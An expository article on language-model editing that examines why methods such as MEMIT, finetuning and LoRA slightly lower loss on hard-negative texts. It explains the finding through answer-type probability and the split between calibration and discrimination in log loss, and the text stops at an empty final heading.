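# Why editing a language model can lower its loss on hard negatives, and what likelihood scores miss

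## What a model edit is and how its side effects are tested

Model editing changes a trained language model so that it gives a chosen answer or shows a chosen behaviour, without retraining it from scratch. An engineer might use it to add a fact the model lacks, such as the capital of Mauritius, or to replace one that is out of date, such as the name of a head of government. Retraining a large model for each correction would be too expensive. Because the rest of the model already works as intended, the edit should be small and leave other behaviour unchanged.

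Researchers therefore judge an edit by its side effects as well as by its success. One test for side effects uses hard negatives, texts that closely resemble the edit but to which it should not apply. In *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that several editing methods slightly improved the model's predictions on such texts, although one would expect an edit to leave those predictions unchanged or make them worse.

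### Probability, loss and perplexity

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the tokens so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. To generate text, a program draws a token from this distribution, appends it and repeats the process. To score an existing text, a program multiplies together the probabilities the model assigned to each token given the tokens before it.

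Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers usually work with the loss, or negative log-likelihood. This is minus the natural logarithm of the probability, measured in nats. Suppose a model gives "Port Louis" a probability of 0.2 after the words "The capital of Mauritius is". The loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61 nats. If an edit raises the probability to 0.4, the loss falls to about 0.92 nats, and at a probability of 1 it would be zero. The loss falls by about 0.69 nats each time the probability doubles.

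A model that has learned a capital should still give some probability to other words that could come next in the sentence, such as "the" or "near". Hewitt and colleagues therefore counted a capital as learned once the model gave it a probability of at least 0.2, which is the same as a loss of at most about 1.6.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it gives the same information on another scale. If "Port Louis" consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.25 and 0.8, their losses are 1.39 and 0.22. The average is 0.805 and the perplexity is about 2.24, as if the model were choosing at each step among 2.24 equally likely tokens. The second token is easier to predict because the first is already in place, which matters for some scoring methods. Researchers use perplexity on ordinary prose as a general check for damage. In *FisherEdit*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026)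 applied up to 1,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text along the way. With their own method, perplexity rose from 10.826 after 200 edits to 11.110 after 1,000, an increase of only about 0.026 nats in average loss.

### Three ways to edit a model

Training sets a model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. The simplest editing method, full finetuning, continues the training on the edit examples. It calculates how each weight affects the loss on the edit target, the answer the model is meant to give, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers this loss, and repeats. This procedure doesn't confine the change to the fact being edited. Hewitt and colleagues therefore added a penalty whenever the edited model's predictions on general text moved away from the original's. They used KL divergence,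 a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

Low-rank finetuning restricts the form of the change to a model's weights. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a method that freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices for each large one, whose product is added to the large matrix. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, a rank-4 pair has 32,000 trainable numbers instead of 16 million. The method was developed because finetuning a model the size of GPT-3 had become prohibitively expensive. In editing, it may also reduce overfitting to a handful of examples, because the change has fewer degrees of freedom.

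Locate-then-edit methods start from a hypothesis about where a model stores facts. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, blurred the subject of a factual sentence with random noise, so that the model lost the answer. They then restored single internal states, one at a time, and recorded which restorations brought the answer back. Besides an unsurprising site just before the answer, they found a strong effect at the last token of the subject's name, in the middle layers of the network. The parts responsible there were the MLP modules, which transform the representation of each token separately. (Attention modules, the other main component of a layer, carry information between tokens.)

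*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) builds on this work with a method called MEMIT, which treats those MLP modules as a lookup table from subjects to facts. To teach a model that Michael Jordan plays baseball, MEMIT first searches for an internal representation of "Michael Jordan" that leads the model to answer "baseball". During the search, it places various random openings before the prompt so that the result does not depend on one context. It then computes a change to the MLP weights, spread across several layers (3 to 8 in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J), so that the subject's name produces the new representation. The computation balances this goal against keeping the layers' outputs unchanged for a large sample of other inputs.

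MEMIT calculates its weight changes with a formula, whereas finetuning adjusts weights in many small steps. But MEMIT finds the new representation by minimising the same quantity as ordinary finetuning on a fact, the negative log-likelihood of the edit target.

By 2026, MEMIT had become a baseline for newer methods to beat. When Yang and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct in successive batches of 100, MEMIT succeeded on 48% of the edits, while FisherEdit and AlphaEdit (2025) each succeeded on more than 99%. MEMIT was not designed for long sequences of batches. In the original work, it inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J at once with a 96.7% success rate. But Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, still count MEMIT's general approach, locate-then-edit, among the field's mainstream paradigms.

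### What an edit has to do

An edit must meet the same three requirements in nearly all of this literature, although their names vary. The baseball example from Meng and colleagues illustrates them.

| Demand | Other names | Test text | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Reliability, edit success | Michael Jordan plays the sport of | Baseball |
| Generalisation | Generality, paraphrase score | What is Michael Jordan's sport? | Baseball |
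| Specificity | Locality | What sport does Kobe Bryant play? | Basketball, as before |

An edit can meet two of these demands and fail the third. A model that answered "baseball" to every question about sport would have perfect efficacy and generalisation, and would fail only the question about Kobe Bryant. A model that had merely memorised one sentence would pass on efficacy and specificity but fail as soon as the wording changed. Meng and colleagues also monitored fluency, since a badly edited model may just repeat a word such as "baseball".

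Generalisation tests vary considerably in difficulty. Most use paraphrases. In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), for example, a model that has learned the answer to "Who is the president of Mexico?" must give the same answer to "Who currently leads Mexico?". Hewitt and colleagues set a harder task. They train a model on a canonical example, a single plain statement such as "The capital of Romania is Bucuresti", and test it on a flowery paragraph about Romania's culture and architecture that names the city only at the end.

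Papers also differ in what they count as a successful edit, so the same success rate can mean quite different things in two papers. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) requires the edit target to be the model's most probable answer. Yang and colleagues require only that the target have a lower average loss than the old answer. *LOKI* (2026) mostly scores exact answers, but on one dataset it counts an edit as successful when the loss is below −ln 0.8, about 0.22 nats. That threshold is much stricter than the 1.6 nats for capitals.

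A test of specificity can check whether the edited model still answers an unrelated question correctly, or whether it gives the same answer as before the edit, right or wrong. *ROSE* (2026), which deals with models that process both images and text, defines locality in the second way.

### Where hard negatives come from

Early specificity tests used questions chosen more or less at random, usually from the question-answering dataset zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction). After an edit about who or what the Sun Public License is named after, a typical test question was which continent Mount Whillans is on. An edit would have to do very broad damage to change that answer.

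In the paper that traced facts to the middle layers, Meng and colleagues showed that testing with unrelated questions detects little of the damage from an edit. On zsRE, GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of these questions correctly before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% after edits by seven different methods. Meng and colleagues argued that damage is most likely among subjects neighbouring the edited one, which random sampling rarely includes.

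CounterFact is a dataset of 21,919 false statements for a model to learn, each with its own test prompts. To test the specificity of an edit, its developers searched Wikidata for neighbours, which are other subjects that share the original answer. If the edit changes the location of the Eiffel Tower, the neighbours might include the Louvre and the Champs-Élysées, which are also in Paris. The developers reasoned that the model represents such subjects in similar ways, so an edit to one is more likely to affect the others. The edited model passes on a neighbourhood prompt, which is about one of these neighbours, if it still gives the true answer, Paris, a higher probability than the false answer it has just learned for the tower.

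CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts were much more sensitive to side effects than the zsRE specificity score. Plain finetuning of GPT-2 XL changed the zsRE score by one percentage point but cut the score on neighbourhood prompts from 78.1% to 40.4%. On GPT-J, it cut the neighbourhood score from 83.0% to 10.3%. The edits themselves succeeded every time.

In *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) approached the same problem as one of classification. They defined the scope of an edit as the set of inputs whose correct answer the edit changes. If the edit states that Boris Johnson is the UK prime minister, its scope includes different wordings of the question "Who is the UK prime minister?", but also "Where is Boris Johnson the PM?" and the true-or-false claim that Theresa May holds the office. A hard out-of-scope example is an input that looks as if it belongs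 in the scope but falls just outside it. For example, one of their edits gives a false class for the vessel USS Lawrence, and the matching out-of-scope question is about the class of another vessel, USS Sumner.

Mitchell and colleagues' editing system, SERAC, stores edits in a separate memory and leaves the model's weights unchanged. A classifier decides whether a new input falls within the scope of any stored edit. It learns from pairs of an edit and an input, labeled 1 if the input is in scope and 0 if it is not. In machine learning, examples labeled 0 are called negatives, so Mitchell and colleagues call the difficult ones hard negatives. To find them, they ranked questions by how similar in meaning they were to the edit, discarded the 50 most similar because these might be rewordings, and sampled from the next 50.

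They measured the damage as drawdown, the share of out-of-scope inputs on which the edited model's answer differs from the original's. After ten simultaneous edits by finetuning, drawdown was 5.4% on random questions and 10.9% on the hard ones. They credit Hase and colleagues (2021) with observing that near misses are the harder test.

These constructions date from 2022, but the tests are still in use. Liu and colleagues describe zsRE and CounterFact as widely used in January 2026, and *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) adds two newer benchmarks, MQuAKE, which tests multi-step reasoning from the edited fact, and UniEdit, which covers 25 fields of knowledge. Yang and colleagues combine CounterFact with RippleEdits, which tests the consequences of an edit for related facts, and EVOKE, which tests for overfitting. Their specificity score still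 follows the CounterFact rule that the preserved answer must remain more probable than the edit target. Some checks are still easy. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* pairs an edit about Superman's fictional universe with an unrelated question about the record for home runs in baseball.

### Two meanings of "shift"

Distribution shift is a difference between the texts a model learns from and the texts researchers test it on. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately build this difference into their task by training on plain statements and testing on natural paragraphs. They describe it as a shift in complexity or naturalness rather than subject matter. The shift is between two sets of texts, so it would exist even if nobody edited the model.

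When an edit shifts a model towards the training texts, texts in the same style as the examples, or answers of the same type, become more probable in general. A model trained on a few hundred statements of the form "The capital of X is Y" might become more likely to produce short statements of fact, or to put a city name wherever one would fit. Neither change would mean that the model knows another capital. Hewitt and colleagues say they want the edited model to recall the capital when a text needs it, not to favour this simple style of statement.

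The hard negatives for capitals are paragraphs that mention a country from the training set and end with one of its other cities. One describes Japan's preserved traditional temples and ends with "Kyoto", and the score is the loss on that word. If an edit about Japan's capital affected this text too, Tokyo would gain probability there, and Kyoto would probably lose some, because the probabilities must add up to one. An edit that stayed within its scope would leave these probabilities unchanged.

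Their result fits neither case. They found that MEMIT "almost always slightly decreases the hard negatives loss" and called this unintuitive. They hypothesized that MEMIT makes a whole range of texts like those in the training set more likely, but did not test this further. The training statements are about capitals, not Kyoto or its temples, so it is not obvious why learning them would make "Kyoto" more likely.

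## The experiment in which edits lowered the loss on hard negatives

Hewitt and colleagues mainly wanted to find out how precisely a language model can learn from plain examples. They used hard negatives to check for side effects, and the drop in the model's loss on them was a by-product. The significance of that drop depends on the rules of the experiment.

The task is stricter than most model editing because the model gets only one canonical example of each behaviour, and its loss on general text may rise by only a tiny fraction. *Teaching Language Models with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a workshop version of the same work, had already required the model to perform well on hard negatives too.

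### Six behaviours and their tests

Hewitt and colleagues built three new datasets and adapted three existing ones. Each has its own condition for success on a test text.

| Dataset | Canonical example | Examples | Test texts | Condition for success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | The capital of Romania is Bucuresti | 119 | 583 | The capital has a probability of at least 20% |
| Company | The CEO of Renault is Luca de Meo | 86 | 403 | The name has a probability of at least 5% |
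| Temporal | A paragraph about a newly prominent subject, such as the singer Phoebe Bridgers | 76 | 486 | A name from the subject's Wikipedia entry has a probability of at least 5% |
| Stereoset | An attribute of researchers is coldhearted (to unlearn) | 1,053 | 1,053 | The stereotype has a probability below 0.1% |
| Gender | The nurse said she / he | 20 | 360 | The two pronouns' probabilities differ by a factor of at most 1.5 |
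| Hard syntax | The pilots screen / screens incoming flight data | 240 | 360 | The right verb form is at least 16 times as probable as the wrong one |

For countries, companies and the temporal set, the training loss is the negative log-likelihood of the edit target, so training makes the target more probable. On Stereoset, training makes the stereotypical word less probable. The gender and syntax datasets use pairs of continuations. Training balances the probabilities of "he" and "she" for gender, and widens the margin between a right and a wrong verb form for syntax.

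GPT-4 wrote the test paragraphs about capitals and chief executives. For each country, Hewitt and colleagues asked it for five varied paragraphs that mention the country, bring up the idea of its capital and only then name the city. These paragraphs average about 110 tokens, while the training statements average about ten.

Hewitt and colleagues set the thresholds for each dataset by judgement. A success rate doesn't reflect a change in probability unless the change moves a text across the threshold.

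### The cap on general loss

An edited model had to stay inside what Hewitt and colleagues call a degradation ball. They measured the average loss on a large sample of web text before and after the edit, and required that

loss after the edit ≤ (1 + ε) × loss before the edit.

The experiment used three values of ε: 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. These let the general loss grow by a factor of at most 1.001, 1.0001 or 1.00001. For a model with an average loss of 3 nats per token, ε = 0.0001 allows a rise of 0.0003 nats. The limit is a ratio because a difference of 0.01 nats matters more for a model with a loss of 2.3 than for one with a loss of 3.4.

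These limits are very tight by the standards of the field. Yang and colleagues measured a rise of 0.026 nats between 200 and 1,000 edits with FisherEdit, which is about 1.1% of the loss and eleven times what the loosest ball allows.

To enforce the cap, Hewitt and colleagues trained for up to ten passes through the examples and kept the last version of the model still inside the ball. All methods were highly sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. For each combination of dataset, model and method, they tried 10 random settings (25 for the Backpack, described below), chose the best on one set of facts, then trained and tested again on a separate set of the same size. The success rates are averages over ten runs.

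The cap limits only rises in loss, so a model may get better at general text without restriction. It also applies to the average loss over web text, and sentences naming a company's chief executive are a small part of that text. A model could therefore become much better or worse at such sentences and still stay within the cap.

### Models and editing methods

Hewitt and colleagues tested MEMIT on Pythia, a family of models trained on the same data. They used seven sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared MEMIT with full finetuning and LoRA.

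MEMIT requires the subject of an edit to be marked, because it changes the model's representation at the subject's last token. The finetuning methods don't require this. To treat all methods alike, Hewitt and colleagues gave MEMIT the whole opening of each sentence as its subject. In "The capital of Romania is Bucuresti", the opening is "The capital of Romania is", so the edit acts at "is" instead of "Romania". They also ran an "oracle" version with "Romania" marked as the subject.

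Their other experiments used GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and a Backpack with 170 million. Hewitt and others had designed the Backpack, a type of language model, to make targeted changes easier. It stores several sense vectors for each word in its vocabulary. These are lists of 768 numbers that reflect different uses of the word. To predict the next token, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far, each multiplied by a weight that depends on the context. The sum determines the score of every token in the vocabulary.

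Sense finetuning, an editing method developed for this model, changes about ten of its roughly 800,000 sense vectors for each canonical example and freezes most of the rest of the network. It selects vectors that have more weight in the example than in general text. To teach the model that the capital of Nauru is Yaren, for example, it selects sense vectors of "aur", a token in the country's name, and moves them towards the tokens "Y" and "aren". These vectors then raise the score of "Yaren" in any context where the model gives them weight, which could include a sentence about some other place in Nauru.

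GPT-J has no sense vectors, so Hewitt and colleagues combined it with the Backpack. They computed how sense finetuning had changed the Backpack's log-probabilities and added that change to GPT-J's, without changing GPT-J's weights. They did not apply MEMIT to either model.

### Two kinds of hard negative

Some of the hard negatives concern other entities with the same relation as the edit. The company examples include the head of Renault. One hard negative describes WeWork, a company outside the training set, and ends with "Led by Sandeep Mathrani". This tests whether the model now names executives from its training set as the heads of other companies. The temporal hard negatives are built the same way, using subjects whose facts had settled before 2019. One is about the space probe Galileo and the asteroid Gaspra.

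The rest concern other properties of the same entities. The sentence about Japan's temples that ends with "Kyoto" is one of these, because Japan is in the training set. Hewitt and colleagues produced such sentences by having a language model find a well-known fact that is true of another city but not of the capital. The sentence had to state the fact before the city's name, so that a well-informed reader could guess the name. For Stereoset, the hard negatives are definitions of the groups in the training set. For gender, they are passages that have already used a pronoun for the person, where the model must continue with the same pronoun. For syntax, they are ordinary sentences with the same nouns and verbs.

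GPT-4 wrote the company hard negatives from the same instructions as the company generalisation set, but about different companies. The examples in both sets have the same style and end with a person's name. The sets differ in whether the training set contains the answer.

The score is the change in loss on the true ending, such as "Kyoto" or "Sandeep Mathrani", averaged over the texts. Hewitt and colleagues set no threshold here because they were unsure how much change to allow. They counted a fall in loss as an improvement because it is usually good for a model to predict the truth better.

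### MEMIT on the Pythia models

On Pythia, MEMIT slightly lowered the hard-negative loss in almost every case. Hewitt and colleagues published these results only as graphs. For all three methods, the changes were negligible compared with the differences between small and large Pythia models, except that full finetuning and LoRA on the gender dataset made the models noticeably worse at repeating the right pronoun.

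MEMIT taught the models little, however. These are the changes in its success rate on the largest Pythia model, in percentage points, within the 1.0001 ball:

| Dataset | Whole opening as subject | Exact subject |
|---|---|---|
| Country | +2.7 | +21.0 |
| Company | +1.7 | +21.8 |
| Gender | +7.3 | +32.2 |
| Hard syntax | +1.2 | −0.2 |
| Stereoset | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| Temporal | −0.1 | not reported |

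A gain of 1.7 points on companies is about seven of the 403 test paragraphs. When MEMIT was given the exact subject, it gained more than ten times as much, so the method can teach such facts under a tight cap. Hewitt and colleagues compared the two versions only on success rates, so it is unknown whether the edits that worked also lowered the loss on hard negatives.

They concluded that LoRA "overgeneralizes somewhat" while MEMIT undergeneralises. Undergeneralising would explain why MEMIT did not raise the loss on hard negatives, but not why the loss would fall, since an edit with too narrow an effect should leave it unchanged.

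The hard-negative graphs for Pythia use the 1.001 ball, while the main generalisation graphs and the figures above use the 1.0001 ball. The looser ball allows ten times as large a rise in general loss, which permits stronger edits. The edited model that became better at predicting "Kyoto" may therefore not be the one that learned so few capitals.

### Loss and success in the same ball

The Backpack and GPT-J results avoid this problem because Hewitt and colleagues report both measures for each ball. Each cell in the table below gives the change in success rate in percentage points, followed by the change in hard-negative loss in nats.

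| Dataset, model and method | 1.001 ball | 1.0001 ball | 1.00001 ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company, Backpack, full finetuning | +5.3 / −0.3 | +0.4 / −0.4 | +0.2 / −0.1 |
| Company, Backpack, LoRA | +0.4 / −0.2 | +0.3 / −0.4 | −0.2 / −0.2 |
| Company, Backpack, sense finetuning | +4.9 / +0.3 | +0.6 / 0.0 | +1.6 / 0.0 |
| Company, GPT-J, full finetuning | +11.6 / −0.46 | +1.9 / −0.16 | +0.1 / −0.01 |
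| Company, GPT-J, LoRA | +16.0 / −0.23 | +16.6 / −0.26 | 0.0 / 0.00 |
| Company, GPT-J with Backpack | +5.1 / +0.35 | +1.0 / 0.00 | +2.0 / 0.00 |
| Country, Backpack, full finetuning | +4.9 / −0.1 | +2.3 / −0.1 | +2.0 / −0.2 |
| Country, Backpack, LoRA | +3.4 / 0.0 | +1.5 / −0.1 | +1.7 / −0.1 |
| Country, Backpack, sense finetuning | +8.2 / +0.2 | +4.3 / 0.0 | +2.6 / 0.0 |
| Country, GPT-J, full finetuning | +9.2 / −0.15 | +3.2 / −0.07 | −0.1 / 0.00 |
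| Country, GPT-J, LoRA | +10.9 / −0.11 | +11.1 / −0.09 | +3.5 / −0.06 |
| Country, GPT-J with Backpack | +11.2 / +0.10 | +6.4 / −0.02 | +4.2 / −0.01 |

The puzzle is clearest in the Backpack's company results. In the 1.0001 ball, full finetuning cut the hard-negative loss by 0.4 nats but raised the success rate by only 0.4 points, or fewer than two of the 403 paragraphs. In the strictest ball, LoRA cut the loss by 0.2 nats while the success rate fell by 0.2 points.

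Full finetuning also behaved differently from what one would expect as the cap tightened. Between the 1.001 and the 1.0001 ball, its gain in success shrank from 5.3 points to 0.4, yet the hard-negative loss fell by slightly more than before. If the model had become better at predicting WeWork's chief executive because it had learned about other executives, the two gains should have shrunk together. (Some learning may have continued below the 5% threshold, where the success rate can't register it.)

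Before any edit, the Backpack had an average loss of 18.2 nats on the company hard negatives, or a probability of about one in 80 million for the true name. A fall of 0.4 nats raises that to about one in 54 million, so the model could not name these executives before or after the edit. Still, the fall is about 2% of the original loss, whereas the ball limited the rise in general loss to 0.01%.

Chance is hard to rule out completely. Hewitt and colleagues give standard errors for the success rates (0.1 points for both Backpack results just described) but not for the hard-negative losses, which they round to one decimal place for the Backpack. A single change of −0.1 could easily be noise. But on the company task, full finetuning and LoRA both lowered the Backpack's hard-negative loss in all three balls, each by 0.4 nats in the middle one. These six results share the same test texts, so they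 are not independent.

On GPT-J, a lower hard-negative loss often went with real learning. LoRA in the 1.0001 ball raised the success rate on companies from 13.6% to 30.2% and lowered the hard-negative loss by 0.26 nats. In the strictest ball, LoRA changed neither. But the size of one effect poorly predicted the size of the other. In the loosest ball, full finetuning lowered the company hard-negative loss twice as much as LoRA did but raised the success rate less.

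In the looser balls, sense finetuning instead raised the average hard-negative loss over the six datasets, by 2.2 nats in the 1.001 ball and 0.4 nats in the 1.0001 ball. Most of the increase came from Stereoset and hard syntax, where the loss rose by 7.2 and 5.4 nats in the loosest ball. Yet sense finetuning raised the Backpack's average success rate by 8.6, 6.0 and 4.8 points from the loosest ball to the strictest, against 5.7, 0.8 and 0.3 points for full finetuning. In the strictest ball, the increase in loss almost disappeared, although most of the gain in success remained. On companies, its gain of 1.6 points in that ball was the largest of any method, and the hard-negative loss did not change. So an edit can teach a model something without lowering this loss, and a lower loss doesn't show that the model has learned much.

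Apart from small changes on hard syntax, the falls in loss occurred almost entirely on the countries and companies datasets. In both, training makes names more probable, and the answers to the hard negatives are names of the same type (cities for countries, people for companies). On Stereoset, where training makes words less probable, the hard-negative loss never fell.

On the temporal dataset, the loss on hard negatives stayed within 0.02 nats of its starting value on GPT-J, even though this dataset also trains a model to assign higher probability to certain texts and its hard negatives also end in names. This suggests that the effect depends more on a shared answer type than on factual prose in general. The evidence is weak, however, because no method learned much from this dataset.

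### The hypothesis in the appendix

In a single sentence of an appendix, Hewitt and colleagues hypothesise that MEMIT raises the probability of many texts "like those in the training set". The hypothesis is untested. They say this could lower the hard-negative loss because the hard-negative test measures only likelihood, unlike the generalisation set, which has other losses.

Their wording doesn't specify what makes a text "like" the training examples. The sentence about Kyoto's temples isn't in the style of "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", but both are about Japan and end with the name of a Japanese city. The WeWork passage doesn't share a company or an executive with any training example, but it too ends with the name of a company's head.

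The remark about other losses is true of only some of the datasets. For Stereoset, gender and hard syntax, the generalisation set uses a different kind of loss. For countries and companies, both sets use the probability of the right answer, but the generalisation set applies a threshold. If MEMIT had made this whole range of texts more likely, the average loss on the generalisation paragraphs should have fallen too, even where few of them reached 20% or 5%. Hewitt and colleagues reported success rates for those paragraphs, not average losses, so their published figures don't show whether it fell.

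Hewitt and colleagues applied the hypothesis only to MEMIT. They noted that full finetuning and LoRA often improved the hard-negative results on the Backpack, but did not suggest why. The same explanation could plausibly extend to those methods, which train directly on the likelihood of the country and company examples, but Hewitt and colleagues did not propose this.

### Later work with the same data

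As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a repeat of the hard-negative test on newer models. The evidence comes from models released in 2023 or earlier, the largest of which has 6.9 billion parameters.

Three later papers, *WISE* (2024), *MEMOIR* (2025) and *LOKI*, use the temporal dataset to test generalisation, but they replace its hard negatives with passages from the Pile, a text collection used to train GPT-J. *WISE* and *LOKI* set the threshold for success at 80%, while Hewitt and colleagues required only 5%.

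*LOKI* tests for side effects by checking whether the edited model gives the same output as the original. After 75 successive edits with MEMIT, GPT-J gave the same output on only 49% of the Pile passages. Its success rate on the temporal generalisation texts was 14%, down from 21% before editing. These figures don't show whether the true continuations of the Pile passages had become more or less probable.

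Hewitt (2024) included the canonical-examples work as a chapter of his doctoral thesis, *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design*. In autumn 2026, his publication list still gave the paper as a preprint and contained no follow-up on hard negatives.

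## How a model can predict texts better without knowing more

The probability a language model gives to "Kyoto" at the end of a sentence depends on the total probability it gives to city names and on Kyoto's share of that total. An edit that makes every city name more likely there lowers the loss on "Kyoto", even if the model has learned nothing about Kyoto.

### The answer type and the choice within it

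The probability of an answer is the product of two probabilities: that the text continues with an answer of the right type, such as a city name, and that it continues with this particular answer, given the type. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log p(answer | context) = log p(answer type | context) + log p(answer | answer type, context)

The loss therefore also has two parts. The type loss is high when the model gives little probability to city names. The choice loss is high when the model gives Kyoto only a small share of the total probability it gives to city names.

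Suppose a passage reads "Travellers who love old temples fly to Japan and visit", and the next word is "Kyoto". The probabilities in this table are invented.

| | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Tokyo | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Other cities | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| All cities | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Kyoto's share of the city total | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Type loss (nats) | 1.20 | 0.69 |
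| Choice loss (nats) | 0.69 | 0.92 |
| Total loss on "Kyoto" (nats) | 1.90 | 1.61 |

The edit lowers the total loss on "Kyoto" by 0.29 nats, because the type loss falls by 0.51 and the choice loss rises by 0.22. A researcher who recorded only the total would see an improvement, but the model has become worse at telling whether Kyoto or Tokyo fits a sentence about temples. Before the edit it clearly favoured Kyoto, and afterwards the margin between the two cities is zero.

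The edited model could get much worse at choosing between cities without its loss rising. Once city names have a total probability of 0.50, Kyoto needs only 30% of that to match its old probability of 0.15. The model could give Tokyo 0.32 and Kyoto 0.16, and its loss on "Kyoto" would still be lower than before.

The equation holds for any set of answers that includes the right one, but how the loss divides into type loss and choice loss depends on the set. The set could be all cities, Japanese cities or all place names. If it contained only Kyoto, the whole loss would be type loss, and if it contained every possible continuation, the whole loss would be choice loss. Researchers testing whether an edit merely made an answer type more likely should therefore fix the set before they look at the results.

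Spelling can also change a likelihood without any change in knowledge. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) discusses how different wordings of one answer, such as "bath" and "bathtub", compete for probability. Hewitt and colleagues' canonical example for Romania gives the capital as "Bucuresti". A model that already gave the capital as "Bucharest" could lower its loss on that example just by switching to the local name.

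### Why hard negatives are sensitive to the answer type

In ordinary text, unlike in the hard negatives, a word of another kind often follows where a name would have fitted. In the Kyoto example, the total probability of continuations other than cities falls from 0.70 to 0.50. If one of them comes next, and their probabilities have all shrunk in proportion, the loss rises by 0.34 nats. The shift lowers the average loss only if a city comes next in more than about 40% of such places. In the hard negatives about countries, a city always comes next.

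The cap on general loss would not rule out a shift like this. Suppose a city name would fit at one in every 2,000 tokens of the web text, but the text never has one there. The average loss would rise by about 0.00017 nats per token, just over half the increase that the 1.0001 ball allows for a model with an average loss of 3 nats.

The changes Hewitt and colleagues measured don't require a large shift either. If the choice loss stayed the same, people's names would have to become only about 1.5 times as likely in total to produce the fall of 0.4 nats on the Backpack's company hard negatives. The fall of 0.26 nats that LoRA achieved on GPT-J would require a factor of 1.3.

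But the answer type can explain only a limited fall in loss, because the type loss can't go below zero. If a model already assigns nearly all its probability to names, its type loss can barely fall. For the type loss to account for a fall of 0.4 nats, the Backpack must have assigned people's names a total probability of no more than 67% before the edit. That is plausible after a phrase like "Led by", where "a", "the" or "its" could also come next.

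Type loss has less room to fall in the sentence about Japan's temples, because the words "throughout the city of" come just before "Kyoto". A competent model probably expects a city already. If it gave cities a 95% probability, its type loss would be 0.05 nats, less than the average falls of 0.07 to 0.15 nats that finetuning produced on GPT-J's country hard negatives in the two looser balls. Other sentences in the set may have a higher type loss, or the edit may have raised the probability of a narrower group, such as Japanese cities. The falls were mostly smaller for countries than for companies, as one would expect if the answer type was clearer in the country sentences. Hewitt and colleagues published only total losses, so their results don't show how much of each fall was type loss.

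### Calibration and the ability to tell cases apart

The same problem arises in weather forecasting. If it rains on 30% of days in some place, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain there every day is perfectly calibrated, because it rains as often as the forecasts imply. But the forecasts are useless for deciding when to take an umbrella, since they are the same on wet and dry days.

Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved that an average score has a separate term for each of these two qualities. His result covers every strictly proper score, including the log loss. A score is strictly proper if its expected value is best only when the forecaster states the true probabilities. DeGroot and Fienberg had derived a similar decomposition in the early 1980s for events with two outcomes. Bröcker extended it to any finite number of outcomes,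 so it applies to predicting a token from a vocabulary.

For the log loss, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, write the decomposition as

E[−log S(Y)] = E[KL(C‖S)] + I(Y; X | S) + H(Y | X)

Here X is the context, S is the model's forecast and Y is what actually comes next. C is the calibrated forecast, which gives the true frequency of each outcome among all the cases where the model makes the forecast S. The terms on the right are:

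- the calibration error, which is the average KL divergence of the forecasts from the true frequencies;
- the lost information, which is what the context reveals about the outcome but the forecast fails to reflect;
- the uncertainty that remains even for someone who makes perfect use of the context.

The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) describes poor discrimination as the loss from predicting the same probability for cases that belong to different classes. In a small example of this by Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, an event has a 90% chance in half of all cases and a 10% chance in the other half. A forecaster who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the two kinds of case apart. The average loss is 0.69 nats, of which 0.37 is lost information and 0.33 is remaining uncertainty, allowing for rounding. A forecaster who always says 20% knows just as little about individual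 cases but has an average loss of 0.92 nats. Changing the constant from 20% to 50% saves 0.22 nats without adding any information.

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, describe calibration error as how much the best possible adjustment of a finished model's forecasts would lower its loss. One common adjustment, temperature scaling, multiplies all log-probabilities by a single number and then rescales the resulting probabilities to add up to one. This can lower the loss considerably without changing which answer is most probable, so accuracy stays the same. When Berta and colleagues trained the image classifier ResNet-18, its calibration and its ability to distinguish classes were best at different points in training, and neither was at its best when the total loss was lowest.

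A general boost to city names is an adjustment of the same kind. In the Kyoto example, adding 0.85 to the model's raw score for every city would raise the city total from 0.30 to 0.50 without changing each city's share of that total. Kyoto would rise to 0.25, Tokyo to 0.15 and the other cities combined to 0.10, and the loss on "Kyoto" would fall to 1.39 nats. Subtracting 0.85 would undo the change, so the boost neither adds nor removes information. The invented edit is worse because it also moves part of Kyoto's share to Tokyo, which adds 0.22 nats to the loss.

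A model's calibration depends on the texts used to measure it. In the country hard negatives, a city always comes next, so the right forecast for "a city comes next" is 100%, and the whole type loss counts as calibration error on this set. The same boost to city names might worsen the model's calibration on ordinary prose.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado show that adjusting the forecasts alone can reduce only the calibration error. To recover lost information, the model has to distinguish cases it previously treated alike. The average loss can't be used to tell whether calibration improved or information was recovered.

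### Evidence that the two parts can move separately

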